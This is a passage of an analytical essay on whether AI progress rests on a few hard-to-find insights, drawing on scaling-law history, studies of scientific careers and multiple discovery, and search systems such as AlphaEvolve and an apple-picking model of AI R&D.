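The list of large contributions may also be too short. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with scale, reaching 7× at 10^22 operations in one and 20× at 10^20 in the other. It also suggests that RLVR was probably the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. No one has measured how that leap varies with computation, but Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was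 equivalent to a 10× gain in pre-training computation. Even with these additions, progress would not look like a sum of tiny ideas.

### What counts as one idea

A count of big ideas depends on where one idea ends and the next begins, and the three usual examples all have clear predecessors.

In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention to a translation network. Earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. With attention, the network could look back at each word of the original while translating. By 2016, several groups had used attention to relate the words of a single text to one another, which researchers call self-attention. Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues combined it with an LSTM, while Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention to compare sentences without an LSTM. One of Parikh's co-authors,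 Jakob Uszkoreit, co-wrote the transformer paper of 2017. The transformer dropped step-by-step reading and relied on attention and existing components such as the shortcut connections from ResNets.

Scaling laws have a similar history. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed that error falls as a power law with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues also covered model size and computation, over a much wider range, and used the results to recommend how to allocate a computing budget. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained more than 400 models and corrected part of that advice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, describes their result, known as Chinchilla scaling, as the correction of one mistake. By that description, 16% of the measured credit went to careful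 measurement within an accepted framing, which is closer to incremental work than to an insight.

The larger contribution of scaling laws was to justify paying for much bigger models. These measurements hardly reflect that contribution, because a compute-equivalent gain cannot measure the effect of deciding to use more computation.

RLHF is older than OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022, to which Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025) dates it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot. After about 900 comparisons, the robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula. OpenAI researchers applied the approach to language models in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020. InstructGPT then extended it to general requests. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3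 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The steps that lead to a breakthrough can depend on each other, which makes it hard to divide the credit among them. Suppose a result needs three ideas and is worth nothing if any one is missing. Each idea then seems to deserve 100% of the credit. An equal split would give each a third, but no experiment could show that this split is right. So we can't conclude from these histories that the breakthroughs were really chains of modest steps, or that premise 1 exaggerates by giving the last step all the credit.

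In an exchange about Christiano's forecasts, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later system need not have 95% of its ability (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He noted that none of the Wright brothers' prototypes "flew but 80% slower". Research can therefore advance in small steps and still produce a sudden change in what the technology can do. For premise 1, this means that a short list of famous papers undercounts the ideas involved, even if the last idea in each chain made a large difference.

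### Is AI progress lumpy?

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued over premise 1 since the 1990s, debating whether AI progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large advances. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, quotes a test Hanson proposed. If half a dozen big insights produced most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly untrue, Hanson concluded that many small insights matter.

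The test shows less than Hanson thought. The equations of the transformer fit on a page, and a beginner who understood them would still struggle to train a large model. Using a big idea evidently requires small pieces of knowledge as well. But that doesn't mean most of the value comes from those pieces, or that improving each one would be worth much.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in 2008. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson argued that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture deserves "only small credit". The growth in computation since 2012 supports his claim about hardware. The LSTM experiments count against his claim about architecture, because on the measured trends LSTMs would have made much poorer use of cheap hardware.

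Yudkowsky later offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence for lumpiness. This DeepMind program learned the board game Go without studying human games, and it beat earlier versions that had studied them. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed by much, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He suggested looking at how citations are distributed across papers, since the distribution is nearly the same in most fields. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be concentrated in fewer papers than in other fields.

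The citation data for computer science fit Hanson's expectation fairly well, since a lognormal curve describes most of them. But Hanson acknowledged that the test has a weakness, because citations may reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The top paper would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a thousand times better, and every field would have the same curve however lumpy its progress was. Hanson thought this unlikely.

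In the later debate, Christiano expected AI with an enormous impact to follow AI with a slightly smaller one, because many people compete to improve any useful technology. Progress in language modelling seemed to fit this view. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models, the best results improved fairly smoothly from about 2014 through 2018, with no obvious jump when the transformer arrived. One participant estimated that GPT-3's result in 2020 was only a year or two ahead of the trend.

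Critics replied that error was the wrong thing to measure. GPT-3's error was only a little lower than the trend predicted, but the model could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples, and nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. Those who saw progress as smooth answered that scores on many practical tasks do follow error closely, and asked the critics to say in advance which jumps they expected.

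AI progress could look smooth even if a few ideas were responsible for most of it, because some methods gain a larger advantage as computation grows. Such a method can look like a modest improvement when it first appears, especially next to a well-tuned rival, and then gradually pull ahead as computing budgets rise. A chart of each year's best result may therefore show no jump, even though later progress depends on one invention. The smooth record is good evidence against a sudden leap in 2017, but we can infer little from it about how many ideas were responsible for what followed.

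### New data instead of new ideas

Another explanation is that most of the progress came from data. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* looks at six well-known advances between 1994 and 2015. On average, they came about 18 years after the main algorithm was proposed, but less than three years after the main dataset became available. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, its planning algorithm was 14 years old and its collection of grandmaster games was six years old. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from 2014, used a variant of a 25-year-old algorithm and a four-year-old set of labelled images called ImageNet.

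Six cases chosen with hindsight are weak evidence, and the result depends on which algorithm counts as the main one. The "variants" of older algorithms also took a lot of research to develop. Networks like GoogLeNet had improved greatly since 1989, and they needed graphics processors that did not exist then. An old algorithm may have lacked the data, hardware or improvements it needed to work.

The Freethink article applies the same reasoning to language models. Each advance let models learn from another source: AlexNet from ImageNet, transformers from the text of the web, RLHF from human ratings, and reasoning models from programs that check answers. The article argues that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and that another design might have learned from the web if nobody had invented the transformer. It cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind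 of network until it performed about as well as the transformer model BERT on the same data. That result makes the transformer seem less necessary, although the researchers already knew what performance to aim for and that it was possible.

This account is a stronger argument against the importance of new algorithms than against the importance of insight. Someone had to realise that comparisons between answers could train a chatbot, or that an automatic check could train a model to reason. Each realisation led to a new line of work, even if the algorithm was old.

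*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) compares the effects of data and methods directly. Patel and Han took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations of computation, the newer data gave a gain of 12× and the newer recipes 3.7×. Multiplying these gives about 44×, but the yearly figure they report for both together implies only about 15×, so the separate gains overstate the total, as they do in the ablations.

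The experiment does not contradict the 88% figure, because it starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The two studies cover different periods and measure different things. After the transformer arrived, better data seems to have improved small models more than all the published changes to the training recipe did. Most of the newer datasets are selected from the same web crawl, using better methods to extract text and filter out poor pages. These better datasets came largely from many people making successive improvements.

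The result may not hold for the largest models. A small model benefits more from carefully chosen text because its capacity is limited. Forethought cites a study in which filtering became harmful with enough computation. Patel and Han also think that compute-equivalent gains understate what changes to models achieved. Many of those changes made larger training runs possible by keeping them from failing, but did not make small runs more efficient.

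Some of the gain from data may also be narrower than it looks. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks, but Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. Millidge notes that nobody minds this loss, but the comparison shows that developers have improved models partly by choosing data close to what the tests measure.

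If AI progress after 2019 came mostly from better data, the consequences for automating research are quite different than if it came mostly from the transformer. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could have found many past data improvements by experiment, training models on different selections of text and keeping whatever works best. This work is well specified, and faster models could speed it up considerably. It has a limit, though, because people can only filter the existing web so many times. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by models can replace new human text, so they could not tell how close that limit is.

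## Whether valuable ideas are hard to think of

Premise 2 of the argument is that the insights behind AI progress take a kind or degree of thinking that incremental work does not. An idea's value is separate from its cognitive difficulty, meaning the ability and effort it takes to think of it. People often infer that these insights were difficult because they were valuable, reasoning that someone would presumably have had a valuable idea sooner if it were easy. Studies of scientific careers find that some researchers are persistently more likely than others to produce important work. This gives the premise some support, but it doesn't show that the most valuable ideas were the hardest to think of.

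### Examples of all four combinations

| | Easy to think of | Hard to think of |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable | Telling a language model to think step by step | General relativity |
| Minor | A new learning-rate schedule | Self-normalising networks |

In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and a version of GPT-3 went from 18% to 79% correct on one test. Players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had already noticed in 2020 that the model did arithmetic better when a character explained the steps. Today's reasoning models rely on the same effect.

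Albert Einstein spent about eight years developing general relativity and had to learn a branch of geometry that few physicists knew. Such a clear example is harder to find in AI, though the LSTM may come closest. In 1991, Sepp Hochreiter worked out why earlier networks that read a sequence step by step could not learn connections across long gaps. In 1997, he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, which largely solved the problem.

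Most research ideas are minor. Newer learning-rate schedules barely improved efficiency in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, and proposing another one only requires drawing a different curve. Self-normalising networks took far more thought. In 2017, Günter Klambauer and colleagues designed a formula that keeps a network's internal numbers in a stable range and proved that it works in an appendix of more than 90 pages, but language models generally use separate normalisation layers instead.

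Hindsight makes the first column of the table less reliable than the second. For example, telling a model to think step by step looks obvious to anyone who has seen it work. How many capable people looked for an idea, and for how long, before one of them found it would be a better sign of difficulty, but historians rarely know this.

### Unequal value without unequal difficulty

Even if every idea in a field were equally hard to think of, some would be worth far more than others because of circumstances outside their inventors' control.

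An idea's value depends partly on timing. The step-by-step instruction would have done almost nothing in 2018, when language models were too small to benefit from it. Value also depends on the available hardware. The transformer suited graphics processors, which were originally developed for video games. In 2020 the researcher Sara Hooker coined the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it fits the machines of its time. Later adoption matters too, since an idea improves as more people work on it. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) adds that citations could have a heavy tail even if scientific ability does not, because early citations attract more.

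These factors multiply, because a well-timed idea is still worth little if no machine can run it. Suppose that timing, hardware and adoption are independent and that each typically raises or lowers an idea's value by a factor of 2.4. The values then follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.5, and the top 1% of ideas account for about 20% of the total value. That is roughly as unequal as the values of American companies' patents, even though no idea in the example was harder to think of than any other.

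The unequal value of ideas is therefore weak evidence for premise 2. A better test would be whether the same people repeatedly have valuable ideas, as we should expect if such ideas are hard to think of.

### When scientists do their best work

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They found that each physicist's most-cited paper, measured by citations after ten years, was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

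Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues kept each physicist's publication dates and shuffled the citation counts among the papers. The shuffled careers had the same early peak, so the peak came from how many papers physicists published at each stage, not from changes in the papers' quality. Papers did not get steadily better before the most-cited one or stay better after it.

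The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton had proposed a similar idea decades earlier, known as the equal-odds rule. It holds that the number of successful works a person produces is proportional to the total number:

H = ρT + u

In one model, a scientist's number of hits equals her total number of works times the proportion that succeed, plus a random error. If one paper in 50 is a hit, a scientist who writes 200 papers can expect four hits, most likely in the years when she writes the most.

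*Strict Equal Odds* (2020) explains that the usual form of the rule lets ρ differ from person to person. Under this form, a given scientist's odds stay about the same from one paper to the next, but some scientists can have much better odds than others. If everyone had the same ρ, prolific scientists would have more hits only because they made more attempts, which would cast doubt on premise 2.

### How much scientists differ

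Sinatra and colleagues compared two models of a career. In the first, the impact of every paper is a random draw from one distribution, so scientists differ only in how many papers they write. This did not match the data, in which the scientists with the biggest hits also tended to have more citations for their other papers. The second model fitted much better:

impact = Q × p

Q is fixed for each scientist, and p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that all scientists share. Q depends on the average of the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, so one famous paper hardly changes it.

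Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5. In the model, the most-cited of 100 papers by a physicist with a Q of 1.2 can be expected to receive about 30 citations, compared with about 250 for a physicist with a Q of 10. Writing twice as many papers would add only seven citations to the expected total for the top paper at a Q of 1.2, and more than 50 at a Q of 10.

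Q was also stable. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce. Ranking scientists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or by their most-cited paper.

Even so, p accounted for about 82% of the variance between papers on a logarithmic scale (0.93, compared with 0.21 for Q). On these figures, a one-in-a-thousand paper typically combines a Q about 1.8 times the median with a p about 15 times the median. A Q that high would put the author at about the edge of the top tenth of these physicists.

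The same figures also lend some support to premise 2. A physicist with a Q 2.5 times the median is in roughly the top 2%, and each of her papers is about 20 times as likely to reach the one-in-a-thousand level as a median physicist's. A moderate advantage that lasts a whole career therefore greatly raises the chance of an extreme result.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 kinds of creative work and found that p accounted for less of the variation than in the earlier study, with 52% in theoretical computer science and 56% in astronomy. This may be partly because the earlier study included only physicists who had lasted 20 years. If the weakest had already left, Q would vary less among those who remained.

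### What the two factors contain

Janosov and colleagues interpret p as luck, but it includes everything that differs between one person's papers. Suppose a physicist spends five years on a deep problem and a week on a routine calculation, and the first paper gets a hundred times as many citations. In the model, the whole difference comes from p, so some of the 82% could reflect how hard the ideas were. The random-impact rule has the same limitation, since it describes when a person's best paper appears, not how much thought went into it. This research therefore supports the claim that breakthroughs are a matter of luck only if one already assumes that they are.

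Q also covers more than its usual interpretation suggests, because it includes everything about a scientist that stays the same. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra says that Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and may reflect institutions, location and gender. Q can also be quite misleading for film directors. Janosov and colleagues give Christopher Nolan a Q of 1,719 and Michael Curtiz, the director of *Casablanca*, a Q of 4.8. They treat Curtiz as a one-hit wonder, although he also directed *The Adventures of Robin Hood* and *Mildred Pierce*. The study measured a film's impact by how many users of a website had rated it, which probably favours recent films.

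*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) shows that one scientist can write several of the most-cited papers even when all scientists have equal ability. Earlier research had used misprints repeated across reference lists to estimate that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. Simkin simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. The first citations were random, but authors then preferred to copy citations to scientists who already had many. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. With purely random citations, the chance of this would be about 0.2%.

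The simulation shows only that fame could produce the pattern. Simkin also checked a list of highly cited scientists and found 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The list included fewer than 1% of mathematicians, so citations are related to ability. But it left out most of the winners, including Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

Q can also hide changes during a career. According to *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), a person's best works tend to come close together, though the streak can begin at any time. One possible reason is that a single good idea leads to several successful papers. If so, counting successful papers overstates how often a person has a new insight.

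### Simultaneous discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus at about the same time, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Such coincidences should seldom happen if these ideas need a rare mind. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 of them and concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever makes it.

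In 1961 the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that every discovery is potentially a multiple, meaning one that several people make independently. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling discoveries with a single discoverer "the exception requiring distinctive explanation". One of his examples, described in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made them again.

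AI research also has cases of multiple independent discovery. Several researchers independently developed versions of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter of a network affects its error. Several groups also used self-attention before the transformer appeared.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples, identifying them as papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, so that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. It found that breakthroughs usually came as multiples. But this method may overcount multiples, because two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same idea, much as cars and bicycles both replaced horses.

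Li and colleagues also found that the number of discoverers per discovery followed a power law. If discoveries were independent events with the same average rate, the numbers would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups of discoverers are extremely rare. The power law's heavier tail suggests that some ideas attract many people at once, perhaps because they are easier or more fashionable.

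In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) himself pointed out a larger problem with inferring ease from simultaneous discovery. We usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. Suppose that 100 capable people work on a problem and each has a 2% chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, and the chance of a simultaneous discovery, where two or more succeed, is 60%, even though about 98 of the 100 fail. With only ten people, the chance that anyone solves it falls to 18%.

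Simultaneous discoverers may all be exceptional, as Newton and Leibniz were. Merton thought genius still mattered because, although other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, it would have taken a considerable number of them. His account undermines the belief that a breakthrough needs one particular person, but leaves open whether it needs someone with unusual ability.

### Small advantages that multiply

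In 1957 William Shockley, who had shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, examined how many papers and patents researchers at Bell Laboratories and other institutions produced. The numbers roughly followed a lognormal distribution. He suggested that publishing a paper requires success at eight steps:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write it up
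5. writing adequately
6. learning from criticism
7. submitting the paper
8. making the changes that a journal asks for

If a person's chances of success at these steps are p₁ to p₈, her output is proportional to their product:

output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

When output is the product of eight steps, someone 1.5 times as good as average at every step produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), and someone 0.8 times as good produces about a sixth as much (0.8⁸). Fairly small differences in ability can thus lead to large differences in output. The spread in Q would need even smaller differences. If Q were the product of eight independent abilities, people would typically differ by only about 18% in each.

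Shockley's model of research output weakens the claim that top researchers have a special kind of mind. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's commentary on it, notes that academics tend to credit productive scientists with good ideas, although two of the model's eight steps are about coping with rejection. A researcher with 26 times the average output may be only 1.5 times as good at thinking of problems. If the eight abilities are unrelated, only one person in 256 is above the median in all of them.

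But the model also lets defenders of premise 2 explain how one weakness could cancel many strengths. An AI model that was 1.5 times as good as an average researcher at seven of the steps, but a hundredth as good at thinking of problems, would produce about a sixth as much as the average researcher on its own. If a person of average ability supplied the problems fast enough, the pair would produce about 17 times as much as the average researcher. Readers of the commentary make the same point about human teams, in which collaborators can make up for each other's weaknesses.

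Shockley's model concerns the number of papers, not the value of the ideas in them. Other readers of the commentary point out that a lognormal distribution can also arise when early success brings money and colleagues that lead to more success.

### Having, recognising and developing an idea

The hard part of a breakthrough can be thinking of the idea, recognising its importance, or making it work. For step-by-step reasoning, thinking of the idea seems to have been the easiest of the three. Players of AI Dungeon had the basic idea in 2020. Over the next two years, researchers recognised its importance and measured its effect on standard tests. Developers then had to make it work as a way of training models, and the first reasoning models did not appear until 2024.

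Researchers can overlook a valuable idea even after it is published. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when others reported similar results. Merton argued that rediscoveries are useful because a field may miss an idea the first time. Researchers can sometimes test an idea instead of relying on judgement to recognise its value. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try the step-by-step instruction in an afternoon. The transformer was harder to judge, because a small experiment would have understated its advantage.

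The consequences of premise 2 depend on which stage is hard. If the hard part is having the idea, models that never propose anything important will hold up progress. If it is recognising the idea's value, models may already be proposing good ideas without anyone noticing, and the tests that researchers have begun to run on models' judgement become especially relevant. If it is making the idea work, much of the difficulty is in engineering and experiments, the parts of research that models do best. Defenders of the argument usually mean that having or recognising the idea is hard, but many of the famous examples, such as neural networks with many layers, took decades of work to get working.

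### Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI

An idea that is hard for people to think of may not be hard for AI. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a task's difficulty for people is at best a weak predictor of its difficulty for AI. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that formal reasoning has been easier to automate than perception and movement. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

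Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals very good at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent. Erdil adds that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed everyone else. Nearly everyone sees and walks well, so these abilities seem easy, while chess seems hard because people differ so much at it. He proposes that tasks with a wider gap between the median person and the best, given the same amount of training, are likely to be automated earlier.

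He therefore thinks AI is likely to automate the abstract reasoning in mathematics and scientific research, including AI research, relatively early. On this view, evidence for premise 2 could count against premise 3. If a few scientists have a high Q because they are much better at reasoning, that would suggest that evolution has not perfected human reasoning and that machines could surpass it fairly soon.

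Erdil calls the picture speculative. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so he does not claim that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. He also names a lack of good training data as the main obstacle to automating research. This obstacle may be especially large for insight. Developers can collect millions of examples of working software, but few records show how someone came to think of a breakthrough. Models' recent success in mathematics and programming fits Erdil's forecast, but both fields have many problems whose answers a computer can check.

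### What survives of premise 2

The career studies support a modest version of premise 2, that some researchers are persistently more likely to produce important work and that ability is probably part of the reason. They provide no evidence for the stronger version, that insight takes a different kind of thinking, but they could not have detected such a difference because citation counts don't show how anyone thought of an idea.

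Defenders can therefore still say that some of the ideas AI research needs next will be hard to think of. But they cannot infer this from the value of past ideas, and they need a separate reason to expect that ideas that are hard for people to think of will also be hard for models. Even if a model is unlikely to succeed on any one attempt, it could make far more attempts than any physicist.

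## Whether many cheap attempts can replace rare insight

If breakthroughs depend partly on luck, an AI company could use models to make far more attempts. The value of the extra attempts depends on how likely they are to produce exceptionally valuable results, and on how valuable those results are. The strategy fails if the model cannot propose the breakthrough at all, if it keeps proposing the same ideas, or if picking out the breakthrough from the other attempts takes too many resources.

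### The best of many attempts

Let F(x) be the chance that one attempt is worth more than x. Out of N independent attempts, we expect N·F(x) to be worth more than x. The best attempt's value is usually close to the x at which N·F(x) = 1, so solving F(x) = 1/N for x shows how the best attempt improves as N grows.

1. For a Pareto distribution with minimum value m, (m/x)^α = 1/N, so x = m·N^(1/α).
2. For an exponential distribution with an average of 1, e^(−x) = 1/N, so x = ln N.
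3. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), with x in standard deviations above the average, F(x) falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so x ≈ √(2 ln N).

The exact averages differ from these values but grow in much the same way. For 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, the formula gives 3.7 standard deviations, while the exact average is 3.2.

| Distribution of value | Best of 10,000 attempts compared with best of 1,000 |
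|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 8.1 times as valuable |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 4.6 times as valuable |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | About 2.5 times as valuable |
| Exponential, average of 1 | 2.3 units more (9.8 instead of 7.5) |
| Normal | 3.9 standard deviations above the average instead of 3.2 |

A theorem in Jones (2023), *Recipes and Economic Growth*, helps explain the table. Whatever the distribution, the chance that the next attempt beats the best of the previous N is about 1/N. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 therefore produces about 2.3 new records on average in every row. The rows differ in how far each new record exceeds the last. With α = 1.5, a new record is typically about twice the old one, while under the exponential distribution it is one unit higher on average.

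The data on citations and patents cannot show which row describes AI research, and they may overstate how well mass search works. Some of the most valuable ideas owe much of their value to years of later work by other people. A field can develop only a few ideas at a time, so 10,000 proposals in one year cannot all receive that work.

### When the number of attempts keeps growing

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain long-run growth. Research employment in the United States rose sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explains this with a model in which researchers draw production techniques at random. A technique counts as a breakthrough only if it beats every earlier one, so as the best technique improves, each further breakthrough takes more attempts.

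An earlier version, Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, shows why the tail has to be heavy. If a constant number of patents a year keeps productivity growing at a constant rate, the average patent must improve productivity by a constant percentage, which requires a Pareto distribution. To find the growth rate of technology, divide the growth rate of total attempts by the Pareto exponent α. With α = 1.5, total attempts must grow by 3% a year for technology to improve by 2% a year.

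If models let an AI company make ten times as many attempts as it had ever made before, its best idea would become 4.6 times as valuable. Another gain of that size would require another tenfold increase in attempts.

Jones found that growth could continue with a thin tail if ideas are combinations of other ideas. A cook with M ingredients, each of which can go into a dish or stay out, has 2^M possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. If the value of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the value of the best recipe grows in proportion to ln(2^M), which is about 0.69M. Going from 100 ingredients to 200 raises the number of recipes from about 10^30 to about 10^60, which doubles the value of the best one.

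Nobody can test 10^60 recipes. Jones repeats the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream", and suggests that researchers can discard such ideas at once, much as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line. This is a reasonable answer for economic growth, but it weakens the case for replacing insight with many attempts, because a researcher who can dismiss nearly all the recipes without testing them already has very good judgement.

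The evidence for Jones's version is also indirect. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of patents, while Jones's predicts a growing one. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. The later rise fits Jones's model better, though he acknowledges that changes in patent law may account for part of it. He also treats every recipe as an independent draw, although two recipes that share 99 of their 100 ingredients probably have similar values.

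### Searches that build on their own results

Most real search systems start from their best results so far rather than making independent attempts. This can greatly reduce the number of tests they need. Suppose a design has four parts with ten options each. Testing every complete design takes 10,000 tests, but if each part affects the score separately, 40 are enough. The saving depends on the score improving when only some of the parts are right. If the design is worthless until all four are right, the search may need thousands of tests again.

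Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, relies on partial credit. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a promising program from a database, along with others that may serve as inspiration.
2. A language model proposes changes to the program.
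3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The database stores the result, and favours programs that score well while keeping a varied collection.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of outputs from small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of outputs and performs better with stronger models. Its prompts also contain much more information, so the model may not explain all of the improvement, but the comparison suggests that better proposals can replace a great many attempts.

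Its best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. It did this by rewriting a standard optimisation program, which took 15 successive changes according to Google DeepMind (2025). Some of the changes added random noise to help the program explore, and one added a penalty that pushed the numbers in the solution towards whole or half values.

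Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, though one improvement only moved a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling method that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also made one component of Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

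These results are useful, and the matrix method had eluded specialists for decades. But in each case people chose the goal and wrote the evaluator, which can be a large part of the work. AlphaEvolve could generate attempts easily, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide the system to valid solutions.

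Other researchers soon built open-source systems of the same kind, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach does not depend on Google's private software.

The result closest to a new idea in AI research is a rule for how a reinforcement learning agent changes its behaviour after it sees the results of its actions. People designed the standard rules by hand. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) represented the rule as a neural network, used it to train many agents, and adjusted it so that agents would learn to collect more reward.

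A summary of the work, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports that the rule outperformed earlier hand-designed ones on Atari games, with a score of 13.86 on a scale where a human player scores 1. It also worked on sets of games not used in the search, and a second rule, discovered using more varied environments, performed even better.

Oh and colleagues found that agents using the rule learned to predict events such as large rewards some time in advance, although nobody had specified what the predictions should mean. The search therefore did much more than tune a known formula. But the researchers had the idea of searching for a learning rule, decided what form it could take and chose reward as the measure of success. The search also calculated which small adjustments would help, so its success is weak evidence of what many blind attempts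 would find.

### Ideas out of reach

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a breakthrough, a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, but no number of attempts will help if the chance is zero. The two cases are hard to tell apart, because 10,000 failures in a row show only that the chance per attempt is probably below about 3 in 10,000.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explore what happens when some ideas are out of a model's reach. Both work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. They picture the undiscovered improvements to a piece of technology as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but an AI agent can reach only a share λ of them. The share of apples still on the tree is

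λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H),

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds apples.

Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them at a tenth of what it costs people. The best plan is to spend only on agents until they have picked about 93% of the apples they can reach, and then spend the rest of the budget on people. At the switch, 44% of all the apples are left, and further spending on agents could not bring that below 40%.

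In this model, running the same agent twice is worth much less than twice as much human work as running it once, because the first run finds most of what the agent can find. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents' work on an optimisation problem in March 2026 at about a week of professional labour in one place and about a month in another, but neither figure can be multiplied by the number of runs.

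One example is an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who let an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but they were things like adjusting constants, and he called the work "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

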